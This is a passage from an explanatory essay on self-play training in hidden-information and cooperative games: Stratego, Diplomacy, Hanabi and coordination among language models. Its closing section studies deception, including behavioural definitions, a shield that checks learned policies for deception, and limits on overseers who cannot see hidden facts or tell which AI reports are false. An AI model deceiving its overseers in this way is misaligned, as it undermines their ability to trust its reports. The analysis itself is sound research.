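Self-play without search has a different problem, which appears even in matching pennies. Let $x$ measure how far Ann leans towards heads, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let $y$ do the same for Bob. Bob wins when the coins match, so his expected payoff is $xy$ and Ann's is $-xy$. Suppose that after each round both players change their policies a little in whichever direction would have earned them more:

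$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + \eta x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. When Bob leans towards heads, Ann moves towards tails. Bob then follows her to tails, and she moves back towards heads. They never settle down. In fact,

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2),$$

so every step takes them further from the equilibrium at $x = y = 0$. If Ann starts with 60% heads ($x = 0.2$), Bob starts with 50% and $\eta$ is 0.1, their distance from equilibrium grows from 0.2 to about 0.33 in 100 steps.

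Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not stop the circling. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied a large family of learning methods in continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps. They proved that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The average of the policies along the path approaches equilibrium, even though the current policy keeps moving. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the result to games with a sequence of moves, under an extra condition.

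When choices are visible, opponents have less need to keep adapting to each other. If Bob can see Ann's choice in rock-paper-scissors, his best reply to rock is always paper, however often she plays rock. Once he has learned the best reply to each option, Ann can settle on rock and neither has any reason to change.

### Remedies for cycling

One remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. In matching pennies, the best responses keep switching between heads and tails, but the averages approach half and half. To play the averaged policy, a program can pick one of its past policies at random at the start of each game and use it throughout. Fictitious play takes a lot of compute with neural networks because every best response requires a full training run. A related method called double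 oracle replaces the plain average with an equilibrium mixture of past policies, but it has the same drawback.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) tracks regret instead of computing best responses. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by choosing differently. Suppose Ann plays rock and Bob plays paper in the double-scissors game, so Ann loses a point. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won 2 points, so its regret is 3. In the usual version of CFR, Ann next plays each option in proportion to its total positive regret, so she plays paper a quarter of the time and scissors three quarters of the time.

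CFR minimizes regret separately at every information set, weighting each regret by how likely the other players and chance were to lead there. Its average policy approaches equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. Cepheus, the nearly unbeatable limit hold'em program, used a version of CFR. But CFR is harder to combine with neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the most direct way to learn from sampled games produces very noisy estimates, especially in long games.

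Regularisation, the third approach, changes what the players are trying to maximise so that the current policy itself settles down. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, studied a method called magnetic mirror descent. At each decision point, its update is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

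Here $q_t(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term favours actions that earn more. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which usually gives every action the same probability. The last term discourages large changes from the current policy $\pi_t$. Solving for the new policy gives

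$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\, \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

A simpler version that uses ordinary distance instead of KL shows how the magnet stops the circling in matching pennies. With the magnet at half and half, the only change is to divide each player's new lean by $1 + \alpha\eta$. If $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.12 in 100 steps, compared with growing to 0.33 without the magnet.

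The magnet is the equilibrium in matching pennies but not in the double-scissors game, where a constant pull towards equal probabilities keeps the players from settling at 40/40/20. They instead reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones keep some probability. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues proved that their method approaches such an equilibrium exponentially fast, given small enough steps and, in games with several moves, a particular way of representing policies. To get closer to a Nash equilibrium, researchers usually weaken the magnet during training. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that there are no known convergence results for this approach.

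### Testing the simple methods

According to MIT EECS, researchers assumed for years that training for hidden-information games needed algorithms built on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods would do just as well. These methods directly increase the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The standard ones, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), resemble magnetic mirror descent because they already limit the size of each update and can include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random.

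The researchers tested seven algorithms on five games: Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm on each game, then retrained the best five from scratch ten times. The study included 7,000 training runs in total. The games have millions of information sets but are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so the comparison did not depend on which opponents the programs faced.

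PPO and two similar methods, including magnetic mirror descent, performed best, about equally well. The programs based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did not beat them in any game, though the one based on fictitious play sometimes came close. The settings used may partly explain the earlier failures of simple self-play, because the successful runs used a larger entropy bonus than is usual in single-player problems.

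This result does not show that the older methods are worse in general. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only one example of each older approach. The researchers also tuned the algorithms that they expected to lose, although they published every run and gave each algorithm the same number of attempts.

### Stratego

Stratego is a much larger test. DeepMind (2022) wrote that methods like AlphaZero are "not easily transferred to Stratego", and that poker methods do not transfer either because Stratego games are so long. Its program, DeepNash, played well but did not reach the level of the best humans.

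In 2025, Sokota and colleagues introduced Ataraxos, which learned Stratego entirely from self-play. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars. The main run took a week on 16 high-end graphics processors, and its computation cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's.

Ataraxos uses the same components as magnetic mirror descent. Early in training it takes large steps and strongly favours randomness, then gradually reduces both the step size and the randomness. Reducing the randomness too quickly brought fast early progress, but the program then stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

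Ataraxos looks ahead without explicitly representing a public belief state. A separate network, trained on self-play games in which the true pieces are known, generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. For each possible move, Ataraxos plays the game forward from many of these arrangements and averages the predicted results. It uses the averages to make one more magnetic mirror descent update to its policy, then samples a move from the updated probabilities rather than simply choosing the move with the highest average.

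This approach avoids the trap in the double-scissors game. If Ann has already learned to play 40/40/20 and her search finds that all three options are worth 0, she has no reason to change, so the update moves her only slightly, towards the magnet. Lookahead still can't find the right mixture from the three zeros, but it no longer discards one she learned in training.

Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, knew that it would not adapt to him, and earned more money for each win or draw. The match is therefore a better test than games against unprepared opponents, but it does not measure exploitability. KataGo was also far stronger than any human when researchers trained programs that beat it, and a similar attack on Ataraxos might succeed.

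### Generals.io and Fog of War chess

Another research group tested simple self-play in Generals.io, an online war game. Two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. They move at the same time, every half second, and see only their own squares and the ones next to them. A scoreboard shows the total size of each army.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with PPO and an entropy bonus. The agent always played against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. At first, random play hardly ever captured a general, so they started the two generals close together and gradually moved them apart. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

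The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public server. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These players won about a quarter and a third of their games, respectively, which could reflect either good play against the agent's partly random policy or remaining weaknesses in the agent.

The agent that competed used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. After early training, this average was consistently stronger than the latest version. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains the ability to handle opponents that the latest version no longer meets, which is similar to the reason for averaging in fictitious play. But averaging a network's parameters differs from averaging policies, and the guarantees for fictitious play do not apply to it.

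Part of the agent's network seems to track beliefs, although nobody programmed it to. After the players had met but before the opponent's general was visible, one component focused most strongly on the 3-by-3 block of the map that contained it 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The researchers did not test whether the agent relies on this component when choosing moves.

Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used new search methods to build Obscuro, the first program to play Fog of War chess better than any human. Apart from its hidden information, the game is very similar to chess, so this is good evidence that AI can reach superhuman play between two opponents even when information is hidden.

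### Why random play makes learning noisier

Even when self-play works, hidden information can make it less efficient. Policy gradient methods need to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO usually does this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which uses what happened later in the game. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows that the players' later random choices add extra noise to these estimates.

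Suppose Ann chooses heads in matching pennies while Bob chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Heads is no better or worse than tails for Ann, so its true advantage is 0. But she wins or loses a point in each game, so an estimate based on the whole game is either 1 or −1. If Bob could see her coin, he would always match it. Ann would lose every time, whichever side she chose, so the estimate would correctly be exactly 0.

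Even a perfect prediction of each position's value does not remove this noise. In many single-player problems, the noise fades as the policy becomes less random during training, but in a game like matching pennies the best policy is itself random, so the noise remains.

Fan and Farina's remedy is to train a network that estimates the value of each possible action. Since the policy's probability of choosing each action is known, the program can average over all of them instead of depending on the one that was chosen. In three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, this lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of standard methods, with about 5% more computation. The improved method also beat the previous best program at *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game. In no-limit hold'em, it won an average of 0.033 big blinds a hand against the strong program Slumbot,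 with an uncertainty of 0.019, which Fan and Farina do not consider a decisive win.

### What training still depends on

Most of the training lesson from chess and Go carries over to hidden-information games between two players with opposed interests. Programs can still learn from self-play with only a win/loss reward, as long as training preserves enough randomness and lookahead accounts for hidden information. The players do not need a shared view of the state, so Premise 2 of the argument under test is too strong as a claim about self-play.

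Training needs an accurate simulator that runs the game and determines who won. In some cases it also uses information that the players lack. Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces by checking its guesses against the real ones, and Fan and Farina's value network receives the full state during training. The Generals.io agent's network receives only what a player could see, so giving the learner hidden information helps but is not always necessary. All of these programs benefit from playing zero-sum games, where a policy close to equilibrium is safe even against an opponent who learned to play in a completely different way.

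## Self-play among players who need to cooperate

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent, so it does not matter which equilibrium a program learns. If Ann and Bob train separately and learn different ones, their policies still form an equilibrium, just as they would if the two had trained together.

In a cooperative game, learning an equilibrium strategy through self-play doesn't guarantee a good score with a new partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of two strangers who each choose one of ten identical levers without seeing the other's choice. They score a point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. For each lever, it is an equilibrium for both players to always pull it. A program that always pulls lever 3 scores 1 with a copy of itself but 0 with a program that learned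 to pull lever 7, although both learned an equilibrium with the highest possible payoff. Choosing uniformly at random guarantees 0.1 points on average with any partner, and no policy can guarantee more.

The same problem arises when players' interests only partly align. If two drivers, Ann and Bob, meet at a narrow bridge, both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. "Ann goes first" and "Bob goes first" are both equilibria. If Ann follows one and Bob follows the other, they either crash or both wait.

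### DORA in two versions of Diplomacy

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested self-play in a version of Diplomacy where players can't send messages. Its program, DORA, started with random networks and used no human games. Each turn, one network suggests promising sets of orders for every player, and DORA estimates an equilibrium among them. The result is used to train both this network and another that predicts scores. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders, so DORA also looks for better sets by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.

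A popular two-player variant, France against Austria, keeps the same map, rules and secret orders. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still exploitable, much like KataGo. A program trained to beat it won 86% of games even when DORA used its strongest search.

Results in the seven-player game were very different. The researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another, so an even share of the score is 1/7, or about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

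| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| A version of DORA that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same version | DORA | 3.2% |

If DORA were stronger than SearchBot, it should have scored more than 14.3% when it played alone, and if it were weaker, SearchBot should have done better in the reverse test. Skill is also unlikely to explain why both DORA runs did badly as the outsider, since they used the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play reached different equilibria. There are many chances for this in Diplomacy because support works only if it exactly matches the supported order. If England supports a French move into Belgium but France moves into the Ruhr, the support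 has no effect.

### Staying close to human play

One way to choose among equilibria is to prefer the one that people already use. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced a planning method called piKL, which penalises a program for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write player $i$'s adjusted payoff as

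$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates human games, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty works like the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, except that it pulls the policy towards $\tau_i$ instead of equal probabilities.

On each turn, piKL repeatedly updates every player's policy in response to the others:

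$$\pi_i^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right).$$

$Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average payoff that action $a$ would have earned in earlier rounds of the calculation, and $\kappa$ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero. Once $\kappa$ is negligible, the probability of action $a$ is proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B is worth 0.01 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program plays B 11% of the time. This rises to 23% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to more than 99.9% with $\lambda = 0.001$. If A and B are equally good, however, the program follows human habit and keeps the 90/10 split for any positive $\lambda$.

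The researchers used an extended version of piKL to train a program called Diplodocus, which draws $\lambda$ from a range of values to represent players who follow common practice to different degrees. It then chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$, so it can predict human-like play from others without copying human mistakes.

They tested two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and a fourth program in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans, who did not know which player was the program. The two Diplodocus versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, using a rating adjusted for opponents' strength. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Self-play from scratch had produced a roughly average player here, although it had achieved superhuman results in the two-player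 variant.

The tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Each of Diplodocus's averages has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the human in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. The fourth program, which learned a best response to imitated human play, averaged 23%, which is also too close to Diplodocus's results to show a difference. But in a larger test among programs, it scored 18%, while the better Diplodocus version scored 29%.

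That test also included a program that started from human games and then trained by self-play without the penalty. It scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%, and its predictions of human moves became less accurate during training. Starting from human games was not enough to keep the program compatible with human play. Meta later used piKL in Cicero, its program for the full game with messages.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

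Hanabi players see their partners' cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. A hint that a card is green conveys its colour. If two partners have agreed to point out only cards that are safe to play, the hint also means "play this card". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the literal content "grounded information" and the extra meaning a "convention".

Programs that train together can develop conventions of this kind and score very well with them. In the paper that introduced the lever game, Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi programs separately with the same self-play method. Although the programs all had the same goal, they averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with one another. One program used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

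### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed a method called other-play to prevent arbitrary choices. Suppose one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. An agent trained by ordinary self-play learns to pull one of the nine, since its copy will always pull the same one. But strangers have no way to agree on which of the nine to pull, so they match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do much better by both choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

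Other-play finds this answer by training each program with a partner that uses the same policy under different labels:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

$J$ is the team's expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\Phi$ contains every relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, these relabellings shuffle the nine identical levers. In Hanabi, they shuffle the five colours, so a rule like "blue means discard" stops working.

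In Hanabi, other-play raised the score of separately trained programs playing together from 2.52 to 15.32. When the programs also had to predict which of their cards were playable, the score was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with other-play and 9.15 with self-play. This self-play program had averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies, so good results with such copies do not guarantee good results with people.

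Other-play requires knowing a game's symmetries in advance, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. Ranks in Hanabi are not interchangeable, so two programs could still give different meanings to "hint a 1" and "hint a 2". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that other-play can also have several incompatible best solutions and does not choose between them consistently. They added a tie-breaking rule that is provably optimal for the formal problem, but concluded that this problem must be the wrong one, since its solution relies on arbitrary tie-breaking.

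### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning controls how a program interprets its partner's actions. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5 points.

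Teams trained by self-play learn to use the light as a signal and score 10. In about half of the teams "on" means cat, and in the rest it means dog. When players from separately trained teams are paired, they score 10 if their signals match and −10 if they don't, so they average about zero.

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually random play. While learning a new policy $\pi_1$, it assumes that all past actions came from $\pi_0$ and that all future actions will come from $\pi_1$. If $h_i$ is everything player $i$ has seen, its value is

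$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim B_{\pi_0}(h_i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(h)\right],$$

where $B_{\pi_0}(h_i)$ gives the probabilities of the possible true histories $h$ if everyone had played $\pi_0$ so far.

If Alice had switched the light on at random, Bob would learn nothing from it. Guessing would then be worth 0 on average, so he would decline and take 0.5. If she removes the barrier, he sees the animal and guesses correctly, for a total of $10 - 5 = 5$. Alice therefore removes the barrier. A program that learned a best response to random play would instead end the game for 1 point, because a Bob who plays randomly would guess at random even after seeing the animal.

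Off-belief learning has only one solution for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness, so separate runs should agree. In Hanabi, programs trained this way from random play scored 20.92 with copies of themselves and 20.85 with separately trained programs. Playing without conventions therefore lowers the score by about three points compared with the best self-play teams. Repeating the method, using each result as the next $\pi_0$, brings conventions back in a predictable order. After four rounds, the scores were 24.10 with copies and 23.76 with separately trained programs.

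*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using bots as stand-ins for human partners. The bots learned from more than 100,000 games between people, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. In two-player Hanabi, off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points with these bots, other-play 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. The bots averaged 22.76 with each other.

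### How much is due to hidden information?

If Ann pulls her lever first and Bob can see which one she chose, he pulls the same one, whatever he learned in training. The coordination problem disappears in the same way in any perfect-information game in which the players share every payoff. Each position has a single value, the best score the team can still reach, and a player who makes a best move leaves that value unchanged. Two perfect players would therefore reach the best score even if they broke ties differently. They need conventions only if something is hidden, such as a card or a simultaneous choice.

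Players with mixed interests can learn mismatched strategies even when every move is visible. Suppose Ann can keep a point or give it up, and if she gives it up, Bob decides whether she gets three points or none. Bob's payoff is the same whichever he chooses. In one equilibrium, Ann gives up the point because Bob would give her three, while in another she keeps it because he would give her none. If Ann has learned the first equilibrium and Bob the second, she gives up her point and gets nothing. This could not happen if their interests were directly opposed or fully shared, because any choice that didn't affect Bob's payoff wouldn't affect Ann's either.

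The table assumes that all players play perfectly from every position but trained separately.

| | Two players, opposed interests | Fully shared interests | Mixed interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Policies fit | Policies fit | Policies may clash |
| Something hidden | Policies fit | Policies may clash | Policies may clash |

Self-play's failure in Diplomacy comes mostly from mixed interests. Self-play succeeds in Stratego, which hides far more than no-press Diplomacy. DORA played two versions of Diplomacy with secret simultaneous orders, but self-play produced a superhuman player only in the version without potential allies. The number of players does not seem to be the main cause, because Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play also works in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. Secret orders still contribute to the failure, since an ally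 who could see England's support order could match it.

Hanabi players have no conflict of interest, so their private conventions depend on hidden information. Mistakes also last longer in Hanabi. If Bob sees Ann pull an unexpected lever, he can respond without knowing why she did it, but if she gives him an unexpected hint, he has to work out what it implies about cards he cannot see.

Some programs fail with strangers for a simpler reason: they face situations they did not meet in training, as KataGo did with rings of stones. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together in a small kitchen that both can see in full. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that self-play programs in one kitchen scored 163 with their usual partners and 59 with strangers. The researchers then started training games from situations that had come up between mismatched partners, while still training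 each program only with itself. The score with strangers rose to 140, so unfamiliar situations had caused most of the gap. This training was no longer enough when the researchers restricted what each cook could see and hid the recipe from some of them.

### Do language models escape the problem?

Language models partly avoid this problem because they learn from human text first, so they start with English and many other human conventions. Programs trained only with copies of themselves would be very unlikely to invent these conventions. But language models still need to keep them during later training, and to recognise when a partner may not share one.

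The Diplomacy program that started from human games lost some of its human-like play during self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues saw something similar in Hanabi. When self-play started from a program that imitated human players, with no penalty for departing from that imitation, the resulting programs were weak, incompatible with people or both. Neither experiment trained a language model, but a language model that practises mainly with copies of itself could drift from human-like behaviour for the same reason.

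*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older language models on nine small coordination games. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that turning the light on should usually mean cat, while GPT-5.2 described dog as the natural meaning. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier about 5% of the time instead of 75%. It nearly always turned the light on instead, whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

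These failures became less common when all the models shared a short written principle of avoiding any signal they could replace with an equivalent one. With it, GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games, and Grok 4.1 Fast in six. But the principle made the models too cautious in games where partners had time to develop a convention as they played.

Newer models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program for a cooperative game and test it against itself. They asked for a program that would work well with others written independently. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with copies of themselves and −30 with unfamiliar partners. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with copies and 218 with unfamiliar partners. Programs by different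 models also worked well together.

In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.34 with the human-like bots, close to off-belief learning's 19.70. With another bot that follows the conventions of an online Hanabi community, they scored 14.87, while off-belief learning scored only 5.19. After the model received a written description of those conventions, its programs scored 20.25 with that bot, nearly as much as the bot scores with itself. Without such a description, a programmer would have to code such conventions by hand or have a program learn them from many human games.

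Similar training data may explain some of this success, since it could lead the models to the same conventions. Memorised solutions probably don't explain it, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard OvercookedV2 kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. All the partners were programs, so the results are only indirect evidence about working with people.

Chirra and colleagues also changed the instructions to ask for the highest possible score with copies. More capable models then wrote programs that scored higher with copies but had a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. The more capable models did better at whichever kind of coordination the instructions asked for.

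## Bluffing, lying and deception

Hanabi players want their partners to read their hints correctly. When interests conflict, a player may instead want others to draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose Bob holds a weak card in a poker game and wants Ann to fold. If he keeps quiet about his card, he withholds information. If he bets as he would with a strong card, he bluffs by action. If he tells her that his card is strong, he states a falsehood. Deception, in the usual philosophical sense, means intentionally causing a false belief. Bob deceives Ann if she folds because she wrongly believes his card is strong, and he acted to cause that belief.

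Lying and deceiving can each happen without the other. A lie deceives nobody if nobody believes it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that some top Diplomacy players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue. A broken promise may involve neither lying nor deception, because the speaker may have meant it at the time.

### A definition based on behaviour

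It is hard to say what a program believes or intends, so Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed definitions that refer only to how an agent acts and how it would act in other circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates them for structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another.

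- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement is false.
- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it.

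They illustrate this with a small war game. A general's army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The general knows which, and either defends or retreats. An enemy sees this choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The general earns 2 points if the enemy does not attack, plus 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

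In equilibrium, the general always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. With a weak army, the general earns 2 points by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because the enemy would attack. When the general defends with a weak army, the enemy acts as though the army were strong and would have attacked if it had known it was weak, so it has a false belief. If the enemy were not going to attack either way, the general would retreat with a weak army and earn 3 points. The general therefore defends to prevent the attack, and this counts as deception.

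Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy for deception in every possible situation. They used it as a shield during training, so the learner could adopt a better policy only if it passed the check. They compared this with a method that trains the learner as if its actions could not influence the other player. In the first game, both methods produced an honest general. In a second game, the learner could earn points only by telling the other player about a number that player couldn't see. The shielded learner reported the number truthfully, but the learner trained with the other method learned nothing.

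Both games last a single step and have only a few possible situations. The check also requires the hidden facts in each situation, so an overseer who cannot see those facts could not run it.

### Poker with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn reduced poker to a game he could solve by hand. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Ann and Bob each pay one chip and receive one card. Ann can bet another chip or pass. If she bets, Bob either calls by matching her chip or folds. If she passes, Bob can also pass, or he can bet, and then Ann calls or folds. A player who folds loses one chip. Otherwise the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other, or two if one player bet and the other called.

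A player should never call with a 1 or fold a 3. The remaining decisions are how often to bluff with a 1 and how often to call with a 2.

Suppose Ann has a 2 and passes, and Bob bets. He has a 1 or a 3. He always bets with a 3, and bets with a 1 with probability $b$. If Ann folds, she loses one chip. If she calls, she wins two chips from a 1 and loses two to a 3. Calling and folding are equally good when

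$$\frac{b}{1+b} \times 2 - \frac{1}{1+b} \times 2 = -1,$$

which gives $b = 1/3$. If Bob bluffed more often than this, Ann would always call with a 2, and if he bluffed less often, she would always fold it.

Similar reasoning gives the rest of the solution. If Bob holds a 2 when Ann bets first, he should call a third of the time, because if he called less often, she could profit by betting with every 1. Ann has more than one optimal policy. She can bet first with a 3 as often as she likes, but if she does so with probability $c$, she must bet first with a 1 with probability $c/3$. If she passes with a 2 and Bob bets, she must call with probability $(1+c)/3$. All of these policies lose her an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributed to her having to act first.

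Ann's simplest optimal policy is to always pass at first ($c = 0$), then call a bet every time with a 3 and a third of the time with a 2. The table shows Bob's average winnings against this policy, and what happens if he stops bluffing and Ann notices.

| Bob's card | Bob bluffs a third of the time | Bob never bluffs, so Ann always folds a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7/6 | 1 |
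| Average | 1/18 | 0 |

With a 1, Bob loses one chip on average whether he bluffs or passes. Bluffing helps him when he has a 3, because Ann has to call some of his bets in case they are bluffs. Once she knows that he bets only with a 3, she stops calling his bets.

She can do even better by betting first with her own 3s, since Bob still has to call with some of his 2s. He then loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, and calling more or less often would not help. A rule against bluffing therefore costs Bob 1/9 of a chip per hand against an opponent who knows the rule.

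Ann would lose nothing under such a rule, because she can always pass at first. She then conceals a strong card by treating it like a weak one, which is a form of withholding. Even with the cards hidden, bluffing stops being useful to Bob if the bet is twice the initial payment. When he has a 1, Ann is as likely to hold a 3 as a 2. A bluff would lose him two extra chips if she has the 3 and gain him at most two if she has the 2, so he can't expect to profit from it.

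### Does a bluff deceive someone who expects it?

Suppose Ann knows that Bob bluffs a third of the time when he has a 1. She has a 2, he bets with a 1, and she folds. Under the behavioural definition, he has deceived her, because she acts as though she had seen a 3 in his hand, she would have called if she had seen the 1, and he bet to make her fold.

Yet Ann correctly believes that there is a 75% chance that Bob has a 3 and a 25% chance that he has a 1. With the same card, against the same bet, she sometimes folds and sometimes calls, although she has the same information each time. It seems odd to say that she believes he has a 3 when she folds but not when she calls.

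The war game has the same problem. Before the general acts, the enemy believes the army is strong with probability 0.9. The general always defends, so the enemy learns nothing from seeing it, and its estimate stays at 0.9. The general has kept the enemy uncertain without making its estimate any less accurate. The behavioural definition still counts this as a false belief, because it depends on which statement the enemy acts on, not on how confident the enemy is.

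Being wrong about Bob's policy is different from being unsure about his card. If Ann thinks he never bluffs, she always folds a 2, and he can exploit this by betting with every 1. If she also opens every hand with a pass, he wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times the 1/18 he wins in equilibrium. Only the extra winnings depend on her mistake.

An equilibrium bluff thus leaves an informed opponent unsure about a single hand, but it doesn't mislead her about how the player generally behaves. Similarly, an overseer who knew exactly how often an AI system gave false reports could decide how much to rely on its reports in general, but couldn't tell which ones were false.

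### Deception on a visible board

Deception is possible even when no cards or pieces are hidden. A chess player might deliberately leave a pawn undefended so that the opponent will take it and lose a rook three moves later. The opponent can see every piece but wrongly believes that the pawn is safe to take. This trap meets all three conditions for deception. A chess adviser could also lie to a weaker player about a position that they can both see.

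The trap works because the opponent has not calculated far enough. The ring attack on KataGo also works because KataGo misjudges a visible position. A player who could work through every continuation would never fall for either.

Bluffing in poker works even against a player who calculates perfectly, because that player cannot work out the other player's card. The best policy can also require bluffing, as it does for Bob. In chess, an optimal player never needs to set a trap that depends on a mistake, so banning such traps would not weaken it against a perfect opponent. Training a system to win at chess may teach it to exploit weak opponents, but training it to win at poker will teach it to bluff even if its opponents are perfect.

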